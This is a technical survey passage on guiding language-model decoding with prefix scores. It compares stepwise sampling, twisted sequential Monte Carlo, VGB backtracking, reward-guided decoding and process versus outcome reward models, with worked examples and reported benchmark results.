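The gap doesn't depend on the tiny reward for starting with 1. In a second version, a response starting with 1 earns 0.5, and the search uses soft values. Sampling then earns about two thirds on average for long responses, while beam search earns 0.5 unless its width grows exponentially with the length. But if all completions of C earned 0.6 and all completions of D earned 0.5, the greedy search would earn 0.6 and sampling about 0.55. Which method is better depends on how much the completions of a prefix vary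 in reward, and the value does not measure this because it is an average.

Rafailov and colleagues show that, for a preference-tuned model, maximising reward plus soft value, minus the penalty for moving away from the original policy, is equivalent to finding the text with the highest probability under that model, so an ordinary beam search can do it without a separate scorer. They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the ones people had preferred. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which they interpret as a sign of over-optimising the learned reward. The scores were consistent by construction, so inconsistency does not explain the decline.

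### Counting each judgement once

A consistent scorer estimates the same final reward at every prefix, so its scores should not be added together as if they were separate rewards. Suppose a three-step response has scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, and a six-step response has a score of 0.5 at every step. The three-step response is better because its final score is higher, but its scores add up to only 2.1, compared with 3.0 for the six-step response. Adding scores therefore favours longer responses. Multiplying them has the opposite effect, since ten scores of 0.9 multiply to about 0.35, which is less than the 0.49 from two scores of 0.7.

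Differences between successive scores don't have this problem. For the three-step response they are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, which add up to 0.2, the final score minus the score of the prompt. In general,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f(s_t)-f(s_{t-1})\big)=f(s_T)-f(s_0)$$

The intermediate scores cancel, so the sum telescopes. All responses to a prompt share the same f(s₀), so the sum ranks them exactly as the final score does. This holds for any scorer, consistent or not.

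Reinforcement learning uses the same fact to give a system feedback along the way without changing its goal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball. The agent might learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if the bonus is instead a difference between the scores of successive states. *TACO* (2026), on training agents to use tools, gives a short version of the proof, which requires the score of the final state to be 0.

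A search can also count a reward twice if it mixes two conventions for the end of a response. In one, the final value equals the reward. In the other, the reward is given at the last step and the value afterwards is 0. Either convention works on its own. But if a search adds a final reward of 0.7 to a final value of 0.7, the finished response gets 1.4 and beats an unfinished one with a value of 0.9. The derivation in *W2S-AlignTree* assigns only a value to a prefix and only a reward to a finished response.

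The cancellation also depends on adding the differences. Yuan and colleagues define step rewards as differences, but in their experiments they score a response by its lowest step reward. By that rule, the three-step response above gets −0.1 and the flat six-step response gets 0, so the worse response ranks higher. The rule may still work well if a sharp drop usually marks a mistake, but it no longer estimates the final reward.

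### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo builds this cancellation into the search. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) uses learned "twist functions" as the prefix scores.

1. Extend each of K prefixes by one step from the base policy.
2. Weight each new prefix by its score divided by the score it had before the step.
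3. Draw K prefixes at random in proportion to these weights, so that promising ones may appear several times and weak ones disappear.
4. Repeat. At the last step, use the final reward in place of the new score.

The product of the weights along a response is

$$\frac{f(s_1)}{f(s_0)}\cdot\frac{f(s_2)}{f(s_1)}\cdots\frac{r(y)}{f(s_{T-1})}=\frac{r(y)}{f(s_0)}$$

so only the final reward and a constant remain. In the first example, if A scores 0.4 instead of 0.6, its better response gets a weight of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 at the last step, which makes up for the earlier underestimate. Plain stepwise sampling has no such correction. But it comes too late if every copy of A has already disappeared, so bad prefix scores still do harm when K is small. Zhao and colleagues show that the method's estimate of the base policy's average reward is unbiased whatever the prefix scores are. The responses themselves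 only approach the target distribution as K grows.

The final reward can come from the shared scorer, a separate reward model or an exact checker. If the shared scorer provides it, the method targets responses that scorer rates highly. Using an exact checker makes the method target correct responses instead, and errors in the prefix scores then mostly waste computation. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applies the method to mathematics, with prefix scores learned without human labels. Because steps vary in length, the responses can't all advance in parallel, so the search takes longer.

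Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the consistency of prefix scores by the Bellman error, which is how far a prefix's score is from the average score of its next steps. For a response of T steps, they prove that an error of order 1/T is small enough for computation to grow polynomially with T instead of exponentially. They also prove that following a single response without a correction can't reach arbitrary accuracy unless the scores are perfect.

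*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that even with exact values, sequential Monte Carlo needs a number of prefixes that grows at least as fast as the square root of the response length. Stepwise sampling with exact values needs only one. The random draw in step 3 can lose good prefixes even when every score is right. The paper proposes a variant that avoids this by accepting or rejecting each new step separately.

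Golowich and colleagues also tested whether more accurate prefix scores lead to better results. In an artificial task, where the aim was to make a model given one prompt imitate the same model given another, more accurate scores brought the output closer to the target. In mathematics, more accurate scores did not go with more correct answers, and often went with fewer. They leave the reason open. Part of it may be that some sampling errors only shift probability from one correct solution to another, which does not change how often the answer is correct. That would explain a weak link between accurate scores and correct answers, but not a negative one.

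## How inconsistent scores compound over a long generation

When the scores are inconsistent, stepwise sampling introduces an unwanted factor at every prefix. A single factor of 1.05 does little harm, but a hundred of them multiply to about 130. The total distortion depends on the length of the response and on whether the errors tend to go in the same direction.

### How fast the error can grow

Rohatgi and colleagues give a bound for any scorer whose scores are all within a factor κ of the true values, consistent or not. For a response of H steps, their Proposition G.2 puts the total-variation distance between the sampler's output and the target at no more than

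$$\varepsilon + H\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$$

This is the bound for consistent scorers with an extra factor of H. Proposition G.3 drops the sampling error ε when the program can list every possible next step.

The proof bounds the error at each step and adds these bounds over all H steps. The score of a next step may be off by a factor of κ, and so may the total that normalizes the probabilities, so the step's probability is within a factor of κ² of the correct one. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a distance of at most √(2 log κ) between the two distributions at each step. With κ = 1.01, each step adds about 0.14, so after eight steps the bound exceeds 1, the largest distance possible.

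The actual error grows more slowly. Adding up the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the steps (another measure of how much two distributions differ) and converting only the total into a distance gives a tighter bound. If the program can list every next step, the bound is ½ (log κ) √H. For κ = 1.01, it is 0.1 at 400 steps and stays below 1 for about 40,000 steps. But few learned scorers are likely to be that accurate everywhere.

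### A small bias in one direction

Example 3.1 in the paper shows the compounding in a simple case. The base policy writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, choosing each with equal probability. A string earns a reward of 1 if it contains no *c* and 0 otherwise. The value of a prefix without a *c* is (2/3)^r, where r is the number of letters still to come. Suppose the learned scores are exact, except for being 10% too high whenever the last letter is *a*.

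The sampler never picks c, because any prefix with a c scores 0. But it picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, when the right probability is 0.5. A string of 100 letters therefore has 52.4 a's on average instead of 50, which is hard to notice because the standard deviation is 5. A string of 10,000 letters has 5,238 on average instead of 5,000, which is nearly five standard deviations too many, because the standard deviation is only 50. The bias grows in proportion to the length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length.

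The effect on individual strings is even larger. The target gives every string without a c the same probability, but at 100 letters, the sampler produces the string of all a's about 14,000 times as often as the string of all b's.

Every string the sampler writes is still correct, so in this example the bias does no harm to someone who needs only one correct answer. It matters to someone who wants varied responses. It would also lower the reward if the overrated step made later mistakes more likely. Drawing whole strings until one has no c would avoid the bias, but at 100 letters that takes about 4 × 10^17 attempts.

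### A score that comes one step late

In Example 3.2, the base policy writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. The target is weighted towards high rewards enough that about 73% of its digits are 1s. The scorer gives each prefix the true value of that prefix without its last digit.

Every score is within a factor of 2 of the true value, yet the scores are useless for stepwise sampling. The two possible next digits always have the same score, because removing the last digit leaves the same prefix. The sampler therefore behaves exactly like the base policy, and half of its digits are 1s.

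The score shows whether a choice was good only one digit later, when stepwise sampling can no longer change it.

### Deleting text

One remedy is to let the program backtrack. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, start from token-level rejection sampling, which draws one token at a time from the base policy and keeps it only if a verifier classifies the prefix as one that can still become a valid response. Compared with drawing whole responses, this method can save as much computation with a perfect verifier as stepwise sampling does with exact values.

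A learned verifier may reject a prefix only several tokens after the mistake, when redrawing the last token no longer helps. The version with backtracking then erases the last few tokens and replaces them with the base policy's most likely choices, up to a fixed number of times per response. It uses the most likely tokens because the base policy makes more mistakes after unusual prefixes. On Python test cases, Botta and colleagues found gains in accuracy, diversity and computational efficiency over the usual baselines.

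The method is designed to produce valid responses, not to sample them with the right probabilities. Even a perfect verifier used without backtracking doesn't give the right distribution. Suppose a valid response is any three binary digits with at least one 0. Each of the seven valid strings should have a probability of 1/7. The verifier accepts every one-digit and two-digit prefix and rejects only 111. If the accepted digits at each step are equally likely, 110 has a probability of 1/4 and the other six strings have a probability of 1/8 each. This happens because a yes-or-no verifier gives 10 and 11 the same score, although 10 has twice as many valid completions. With backtracking, the designer also has to choose how many tokens to erase and how often.

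### VGB

Rohatgi and colleagues' sampler, value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking (VGB), uses the scores to compute the probability of going back. It starts at the prompt and repeats three operations at the current prefix s.

1. Give the option of deleting the last step a weight of f(s).
2. Give each possible next step a weight of π(a | s) f(s,a).
3. Choose one of these options at random, in proportion to the weights.

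The search cannot delete anything at the prompt, and from a finished response it can only move back. In the version used in the proofs, it also stays where it is half the time.

If the scores are consistent, the weights of the next steps add up to the prefix's own score, f(s), so the program is equally likely to go forward or back. If a prefix scores 0.8 but its next steps average 0.2, the program goes back 80% of the time (0.8/(0.8 + 0.2)). If the two numbers are swapped, it goes back 20% of the time. In the example with three letters, when a prefix ends in a, the program deletes that letter about 51% of the time, compared with about 49% for b, which counteracts its tendency to write too many a's.

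In the long run the two effects cancel exactly. Each link between a prefix and one of its extensions has a weight equal to the extension's base probability times its score, and VGB follows a link with probability proportional to its weight. Over time, such a random walk visits each node in proportion to the total weight of the node's links. A finished response y has only one link, whose weight π(y) f(y) doesn't depend on any intermediate scores. Finished responses therefore come up in proportion to their base probability times their final score.

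The intermediate scores still determine how long this takes. If they are within a factor κ of the true values and the final rewards are exact, the number of moves needed is of order H²κ⁴, apart from logarithmic factors. The H² factor is typical of a walk that goes forward and back about equally often, which takes around 10,000 moves to get 100 steps from its start.

The walk may also stop at an unfinished prefix. It ends at a finished response with probability at least 1/(8κH), so it may need about H runs, for a total of order H³ steps. Making the walk stay longer at finished responses brings the total back to order H², which may be close to the best possible for this kind of algorithm. Stepwise sampling needs only H steps. Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum devised the original version of the walk in 1989 to turn rough counts of a problem's solutions into nearly uniform samples of them.

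### With and without an exact final reward

In VGB, errors in the final score and errors in the intermediate scores have very different effects. If an exact checker supplies the final reward, the finished responses converge to the target even when the intermediate scores are wrong (Theorem 4.1). Intermediate scores that are off by a factor of 2 raise the bound on the number of moves 16-fold but don't change the distribution that the walk approaches.

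If the shared scorer also supplies the final reward, the walk converges to a distribution proportional to the base probability times the learned final score. More computation can't bring this limit closer to the true target, because the procedure never uses the true reward. But the error no longer grows with length. If the final scores are within a factor κ_leaf of the true rewards, each response's long-run probability is within a factor κ_leaf² of the correct one.

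In the example with three letters, suppose the final scores are also 10% too high for strings that end in a. VGB's long-run distribution is then biased only in the last letter. With 10,000 letters, its strings contain 5,000.02 a's on average, compared with 5,238 under stepwise sampling. Stepwise sampling also limits the bias to the last letter if the scores are consistent, but VGB does so even when they aren't.

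Theorem 4.2 covers a more realistic case, in which the scorer supplies the final reward and may be badly wrong on some prefixes, provided its errors are small on average over prefixes of responses drawn from the target. The guarantee is also weaker. Apart from responses that make up a fraction δ of the target, VGB gives each response at least δ/(48Hκ²) of its proper probability, where κ now limits the average error. With H = 100, κ = 1.1 and δ = 0.1, that is about 1/58,000, and the number of moves grows as H⁵. This guarantee is far from practical, but the fraction shrinks only as 1/H, whereas under stepwise sampling in the example with three letters it shrinks exponentially for half of all correct strings.

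A low value of the usual training loss doesn't guarantee even this average accuracy. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' counterexamples, exactly one string of 0s and 1s is correct, and the scorer gives 0 to every prefix up to half the string's length. If the string has 40 digits, the true values of these prefixes are at most about one millionth, so the scorer's squared error is tiny. But a search gets no guidance until it has guessed the first 21 digits correctly, which takes about two million attempts.

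### Experiments with VGB

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop VGB at the first finished response it reaches. This saves a lot of time but gives up the exact guarantee, which applies to a walk that continues for a set number of moves.

They first repeated the task with three letters, using trained scorers instead of an invented error. Small networks learned the values from between 500 and 10,000 sampled strings of 5 to 10 letters, and they scored the finished strings with the true reward. VGB's output was closer to the target than stepwise sampling's, and the advantage was greater for longer strings. The number of moves grew roughly with the square of the length when there was plenty of training data, and faster when there was little.

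Another task tests a score that becomes informative late. Digits come in blocks of four or five, and the last digit of each block is 0 if the digits before it contain an even number of 1s. A response is correct if every block ends in 0. The outcome is already certain one digit before the end of the block, but a network has to learn to add up the digits to predict it. The networks first learned to read the last digit, which is much easier. At that stage of training, stepwise sampling gets each block right about half the time, so with ten blocks about one attempt in a thousand succeeds. After the earliest stages of training, VGB found correct responses in less wall-clock time, and its advantage grew with length.

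The Dyck grammar task uses a small but real language model. A Dyck string is a string of correctly nested brackets. The researchers trained a transformer on strings of 32 brackets, 80% square and 20% round, then gave it a prefix of 16 round ones. This base policy completed the unusual prefix correctly only 2.8% of the time. They trained a scorer on 10,000 of its completions and drew 3,000 new completions with each method. The learned scorer also scored the finished strings, so the task tested a shared scorer.

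| Method | Average steps | Correct | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Stepwise sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |

VGB was far more accurate than stepwise sampling and kept the variety that choosing the best token loses, but it took 23 times as many steps. With an exact checker, repeating stepwise sampling until a completion passed would take about 29 steps per correct completion, while VGB would take about 420. The version with momentum, which tends to keep moving in the same direction, would take about 80, but it was no closer to the target distribution than stepwise sampling in the next test.

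That test used 12 prefixes and the true reward at the end, and compared where the opening brackets fell. The average error was 0.25 for VGB and 0.39 for stepwise sampling, and VGB's was lower on all 12 prefixes. Drawing whole completions until one is correct gives exactly the right distribution. It took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB, and took fewer steps than VGB on two of the prefixes. VGB's reduction of about a third is modest given that it still leaves some error, although the gap would grow on longer strings.

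The results for Python test cases were mixed. The base policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had to write a valid test for a function that appends an item to a list. VGB and stepwise sampling both used the true reward at the end. VGB came closer to the right distribution of list lengths, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2 for stepwise sampling. The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the lists and on the share of different tests.

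VGB's advantage in accuracy on this task also depended on the scorer using an average of the base policy's internal states over all the generated tokens. The advantage disappeared when the scorer used only the state at the last token, which Rohatgi and colleagues suggest may mostly reflect recent tokens. Going back helps only if earlier mistakes show up in the scores. They did in the Dyck task, where the first mistake often came between the fourth and eighth of 17 tokens and the average score dropped soon afterwards.

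### Faster and more general versions

VGB has to make its moves one after another, so it is slow on parallel hardware. Golowich and colleagues prove that sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many prefixes at once and resamples them, can also control compounding if the final reward is exact. The number of prefixes it needs grows as H², but it finishes in about H rounds if all the prefixes run in parallel. The scores only have to be accurate on average in a suitable sense. In the method's basic form, the error falls as the inverse square root of the number of prefixes, so halving it takes four times as many.

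They also prove a limit for methods that choose which prefixes to keep without using scores from later steps. If scores can be off by a constant factor of about 20, the number of prefixes must eventually grow at least as fast as log H / log log H. For 10,000 steps, the theorem's formula gives about one prefix, so the limit matters little in practice. It doesn't apply to VGB, which uses later scores to revise earlier steps.

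Two other papers from 2026 extend the VGB random walk. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* proves that VGB is a special case of a broader class of random walks that can return to earlier states. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* adapts VGB to models that start with blanks and fill them in, where going back means blanking out a token again. A learned score guides the unfinished text, and the true reward applies to the finished text. One baseline uses the same scores but never blanks a token again, so comparing the two methods separates the effect of going back from the effect of the guidance.

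## What a score on unfinished text measures

The guarantees for stepwise sampling and VGB require a prefix's score to be reasonably close to its value. Whether the score is that close depends on how the developer trained the scorer. Searches use at least three quantities as if they were values: the output of a reward model trained only on finished text, the correctness of the steps so far, and the chance that a particular policy will succeed from that point. Only the last is strictly a value, and it applies only to that policy.

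### Finished-text reward models on prefixes

Reward models for chat assistants usually come from preference data. People compare two complete responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a network r to score the preferred response y_w above the other one, y_l, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A difference of 2 between the scores, for example, predicts that people will prefer the first response 88% of the time.

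Reward-guided decoding uses such a network while the text is still being written. A method called ARGS gives each candidate next token a the score

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)+\beta\,r(s,a)$$

and picks the highest-scoring token or samples from the scores. The base policy's weights stay as they are, which is the main attraction. But r(s,a) is now the score of an unfinished response, and the training data contained only finished ones.

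Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that this training leaves the scores of prefixes undetermined. The loss depends only on the scores of complete responses, so two models that agree on those have the same loss, however they score prefixes. One model that minimises the loss scores every prefix 0 and every complete response correctly. In ARGS, this model would add the same number to every candidate token until the last one, so the text up to that point would be what the base policy generates without guidance.

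In a real network, the same weights score both complete responses and prefixes, so the prefix scores aren't random. They depend on how the network generalises from complete responses to unfinished text. A summary cut off halfway might get a low score because it is a bad summary as it stands, even if it would be excellent once finished.

Rashid and colleagues also compared such a model with human judgement. They took 40 pairs of summaries, cut most of them short, and asked two people which summary in each pair looked more promising. The model's choices matched theirs on 50% of pairs at a quarter of the full length, 43% at half, 50% at three quarters and 80% for complete summaries. The evidence is weak because there were only about ten pairs at each length. Random guessing would match people's choices on at least eight pairs out of ten about one time in 18. People may also be poor judges of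 a summary when they see only a quarter of it.

### Training on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues propose a remedy, PARGS, that copies the preference label to prefixes. If people preferred response A to response B, training treats the first i tokens of A as preferred to the first i tokens of B, for a sample of lengths i. This works for the same reason as copying an outcome to every position. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, σ(r(p₁) − r(p₂)) becomes the probability that a response starting with p₁ beats one starting with p₂.

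The score now has a definite meaning, but it is based on the continuations in the preference dataset. A different model or a person may have written those, so the score still isn't the value under the base policy.

The argument also has a gap, because one number per prefix can't always represent these probabilities. Suppose prefix A always leads to a response with a score of 0, prefix B leads to 10 or −10 with equal chance, and prefix C always leads to 2. A and B each beat the other half the time, so they must have the same score. But A beats C only 12% of the time, while B beats C 50% of the time, so A and B must also have different scores. Since both can't be true, training can only approximate the probabilities.

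The loss mostly pairs prefixes of equal length, so it does little to constrain how a short prefix should score against a long one. Best-first search constantly makes that comparison, though token-by-token decoding never does. Rashid and colleagues also prove that PARGS samples each token from a ratio of two tuned policies, one for prefixes of length i and one for prefixes of length i − 1, rather than from a single well-defined target. In general, such scores aren't Bellman consistent, and the inconsistencies can compound over a long response.

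Training on prefixes helped a lot in one task and not measurably in another. When GPT-2 large summarised Reddit posts, PARGS averaged a reward of 2.36 and ARGS 1.57, as measured by a separate reward model for complete text. Part of the gap arose because PARGS sampled tokens while ARGS always took the best one. When PARGS also took the best token, it averaged 2.06. The gain also depended on having enough prefixes in the training data, since PARGS averaged 1.64 with as many prefixes as complete responses and 2.32 with one and a half times as many. In dialogue with Llama-2-7B, PARGS scored −0.88 and ARGS −0.97, a difference that chance could easily explain.

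Two related methods also train on prefixes. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD) uses a squared-error loss at every token to match the score from a reward model for complete text. Controlled decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, has the base policy finish each prefix, scores the result with the reward model, and trains a prefix scorer on those scores. The scorer's target is the value under the base policy, as the theory requires, but every new base policy needs new completions and a new scorer.

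Yet in the summary experiment controlled decoding reached only 0.32, far below ARGS. Rashid and colleagues don't explain this. The low score may be due to how they trained or tuned their version, but it suggests that the right training target isn't enough to make a model a good guide.

### Why cutting at the end of a thought helps

If a reward model for finished text scores prefixes unreliably mainly because they stop mid-sentence, a search could avoid scoring them at those points. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*.

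1. Generate tokens until the base policy becomes uncertain about the next one, which tends to happen at the start of a new idea.
2. Score everything written so far with an ordinary reward model.
3. Keep the new segment if the score reaches a threshold. If it falls short by d, keep the segment with probability exp(−d/β), and otherwise discard it and sample another.

With the paper's β of 0.7, a segment that falls short by 0.5 survives about half the time.

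On a dataset of conversations with human preferences, the reward model was almost as accurate on prefixes that ended at these points as on complete responses, but less accurate on prefixes cut at a fixed length. This is probably because a response that stops at the end of a thought looks like a short complete response. Using uncertainty to choose where segments end seems to matter less. Ending them at full stops gave responses of about the same quality (GPT-4 rated them 7.80 out of 10, against 7.66 with the uncertainty measure), though it took about 55% more calls to the language model.

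Scoring segments also takes far less compute. ARGS and RAD need 5,120 reward-model calls for a 128-token response because they score 40 candidates for each token. Cascade Reward Sampling needed about 39 calls, and generated 100 responses in 76 minutes instead of 239.

Li and colleagues' evidence doesn't quite support their further suggestion that at these points the reward model approximates the value under the base policy. They show that the preferred response gets the higher prefix score and that prefix scores correlate with the scores of the complete responses, but both can be true of a scorer that doesn't match the average score over many continuations.

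Cascade Reward Sampling also reports that longer prefixes get higher scores on average, which counts against treating the scores as values. Exact values would show no such trend, because their average over prefixes written by the base policy equals the policy's average final reward at every length. The scores must therefore include something else that grows with length. Cascade Reward Sampling compensates by raising its threshold as the response gets longer. A best-first search that used the raw scores would tend to favour the longest prefix.

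A reward model's early scores may predict its final score even when the text stops mid-sentence. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) cut responses into 32-token blocks, regardless of where sentences ended. On 50 prompts, they compared the reward model's score after each block with its score for the full response. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement in ranking, rose from 0.42 to 0.84, so the share of pairs already in their final order rose from about 71% to 92%.

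Whether a correlation of 0.51 is good depends on how much of the final reward the first block determines. If a scorer gave the exact value of each prefix, its correlation with the final reward would equal the standard deviation of the values divided by that of the rewards. If the first 32 tokens determine only a quarter of the variance in final rewards, even a perfect scorer would reach only 0.5. The 0.97 after three blocks is less impressive than it looks, because the text being scored is already at least three quarters of the final text. All these figures compare one reward model with itself, so if it overrates a certain kind of response from the first block to the last, the correlation will still be high.

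Quamar and colleagues nevertheless get their best results by sampling most heavily at the start, where the score predicts least. With Llama-3.1-8B, a schedule of 64, 32, 16 and 8 candidates for the four blocks beat the unguided model in 81% of comparisons, against 73% for a schedule that grew from block to block. This is probably because early candidates differ more, and a rough score can help more when candidates differ widely than an accurate one can when they are nearly the same. The variance of the candidates' scores fell by 46% from the first block to the second.

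### Correct so far, or likely to succeed

In reasoning tasks, a partial solution can be correct so far and still have a low chance of success. A correct step can lead to a dead end, as in the Game of 24, or make the rest of the problem harder. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) use a problem about a degree-4 polynomial p with leading coefficient 1 and roots that include 1, 2 and 3. The task is to find p(0) + p(4).

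One correct start is to write p(x) = x⁴ + ax³ + bx² + cx + d and substitute the roots 1, 2 and 3. This gives three equations in four unknowns, and a policy that tries to solve for all four will get stuck. Another is to write p(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − r). Then p(0) = 6r and p(4) = 6(4 − r), which add up to 24 for any r. Both starts deserve full marks for correctness, but the second is much more likely to lead to the answer.

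A wrong step, however, may do no lasting harm. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) gives the equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49, whose solution is x = 1 and y = 7. A policy wrongly writes that they imply 10x + 9y = 25, when adding them gives 11x + 9y = 74. From there, one policy continues with the false equation and ends with x = 3 and y = −1. A more capable policy writes that the step looks wrong, starts again and gets the right answer. The step is wrong in both cases, but its value is close to 0 under the first policy and close to 1 under the second.

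Chen and colleagues compared a PRM trained on step correctness with a value model trained on later success, using a benchmark for finding errors in individual steps. The PRM found errors better in the early steps, and the value model did better in the later ones. This is partly because the benchmark tests for errors, and an early error can still be repaired. A value model can therefore correctly give the prefix a high score but fail to flag the error. Near the end, an uncorrected error almost always means a wrong answer, so step correctness and later success nearly coincide. Value estimates are also generally less reliable far from the answer. None of this explains why the PRM does worse than the value model in later steps, and Chen and colleagues don't establish why.

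BiRM is one network with two outputs, one scoring the correctness of the text so far and the other estimating the chance of success. A weighted sum of the two guides the search. The idea comes from A* search, which adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost. The analogy is loose because the two terms in A* cover different parts of the path, whereas the chance of success already takes past mistakes into account. With exact values, adding a score for correctness could only make the ranking worse. If the sum works better in practice, it is probably because the two estimates make errors in different places.

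BiRM worked somewhat better than the PRM or an ORM in beam search with 100 candidates on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 46.1% of the problems with BiRM, 42.3% with the PRM and 41.1% with the ORM. Qwen2.5-7B solved 62.5%, 60.7% and 60.1%, respectively. These figures use the best beam width for each scorer, so they may be a little optimistic. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the PRM did worse than the ORM (88.4% against 91.2% with Qwen2.5-7B).

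### Two ways to train on outcomes

The ORM in these comparisons is trained on outcomes copied to every token, so by the argument about the training target it is a value model. Yu and colleagues call theirs an outcome-supervised value model for this reason. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models* that copied outcomes are too indirect. To train their token-supervised value model (TVM), they label each token with the share of correct answers among the sampled responses that are identical up to that point.

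Suppose three responses to a problem start the same way and one of them is correct. The shared tokens get the label 1/3. When one of the wrong responses branches off, its remaining tokens get 0, and the tokens that the other two still share get 1/2. Once those two separate, the remaining tokens get 0 in the wrong response and 1 in the correct one. The developer doesn't need to generate extra completions, because the labels come from responses already sampled.

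With a squared-error loss, the new labels lead to the same target as copied outcomes, because copied outcomes already pull each score towards the share of correct responses. Over the whole training set, the two losses differ only by a constant. Any advantage of the new labels has to come from how training proceeds, such as less noisy updates when the network trains on small batches.

The measured difference in accuracy was small. With Mistral 7B, the root-mean-square error of the scores was 0.258 for the TVM and 0.281 for the ORM. With a version fine-tuned on mathematics, the errors were 0.241 and 0.247 respectively. These figures probably overstate the error of both models, because Lee and colleagues estimated the true values from 256 responses per problem. Most tokens late in a response occur in only one of those responses, so the estimated value there is just that response's outcome.

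Individual scores can still be badly wrong. In one problem in the paper, Jon finishes a triathlon in 170 minutes and beats James by 10 minutes. The ORM gave about 0.91 to prefixes that listed James's time as 160 minutes and less than 0.18 to prefixes with the correct time of 180. The TVM gave the mistaken prefixes between 0.35 and 0.45 and the correct one 0.78. The example is hand-picked, but it shows how far a trained network can be from the minimum of its loss.

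The most useful result for a shared scorer comes from using the same model in different roles. This PRM was trained on automatic labels, which are 0 for a step if none of the sampled continuations reaches the right answer. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for two language models fine-tuned on mathematics.

| Language model | Scorer | Best of 256 finished responses | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | ORM | 87.4% | 87.8% |
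| Mistral 7B | PRM | 88.6% | 86.7% |
| Mistral 7B | TVM | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | ORM | 89.8% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | PRM | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | TVM | 90.4% | 90.4% |

With both language models, the PRM was better than the ORM at choosing among finished responses but worse at guiding the search. The gaps are about a point or less, roughly the sampling error for 1,319 problems, so none is convincing alone. But the pattern is consistent with Yu and colleagues' argument for using outcome labels in search. A developer who picked a shared scorer by best-of-N accuracy alone would have chosen the PRM here and got a worse search.

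Lee and colleagues think the PRM drops good steps because it scores them too low. If only the last few tokens of a step are wrong, the training label still marks the whole step as wrong. At the same thresholds, the TVM rejected correct solutions less often than the PRM, by 8 to 14 percentage points, and the two accepted wrong solutions about equally often.

### Scoring progress

Setlur and colleagues question whether the value is the right search score even when it is accurate. They propose to add the progress of the latest step, meaning the change it makes in the chance of success:

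$$V_\pi(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(V_\mu(s,a)-V_\mu(s)\big)$$

Here π is the base policy, and μ is a prover policy, a second policy whose chance of success is used to measure progress. The constant α sets the weight of progress.

In their example, two prefixes have values of 0.6 and 0.3, and the search can keep two of six possible next steps. The steps from the better prefix have values of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50, and those from the other have values of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25. Ranking by value keeps the 0.70 and 0.55 steps, both from the better prefix, even though the second lowered the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.55. If the score also includes progress, which is the change in value under the base policy, weighted by any α above 0.2, the search keeps the 0.70 step and the 0.50 step from the weaker prefix, which raised the chance of success by 0.20.

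If the values are exact and the base policy finishes the response, a prefix with a value of 0.55 succeeds more often than one with 0.50, however each reached its value. The argument for scoring by progress must therefore depend on something the value leaves out. Setlur and colleagues emphasise exploration, since keeping steps from different prefixes makes it less likely that all the surviving candidates share a flaw. Learned values may also often be wrong by a similar amount before and after a step, in which case the error cancels in the difference. Neither reason applies to a single prefix that the search will complete once.

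The choice of prover matters because a prover can't measure progress if it is so weak that it always fails or so strong that it always succeeds, whatever text it starts from. One convenient family of provers draws K completions from the base policy and succeeds if any of them is correct. If the base policy's chance of success is V, the prover's is 1 − (1 − V)^K. The table shows how much progress two steps make under three such provers.

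| Base policy's chance, before and after the step | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

A stronger prover makes the difference between steps easier to see on hard problems but removes it on easier ones. In experiments with the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, K = 4 worked best of the values from 2 to 32. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better basis for the prover than the 27-billion one. Setlur and colleagues explain such cases with a theorem that training brings more improvement when the prover's progress varies more across the base policy's steps, as long as the two policies don't disagree too strongly about which steps are good.

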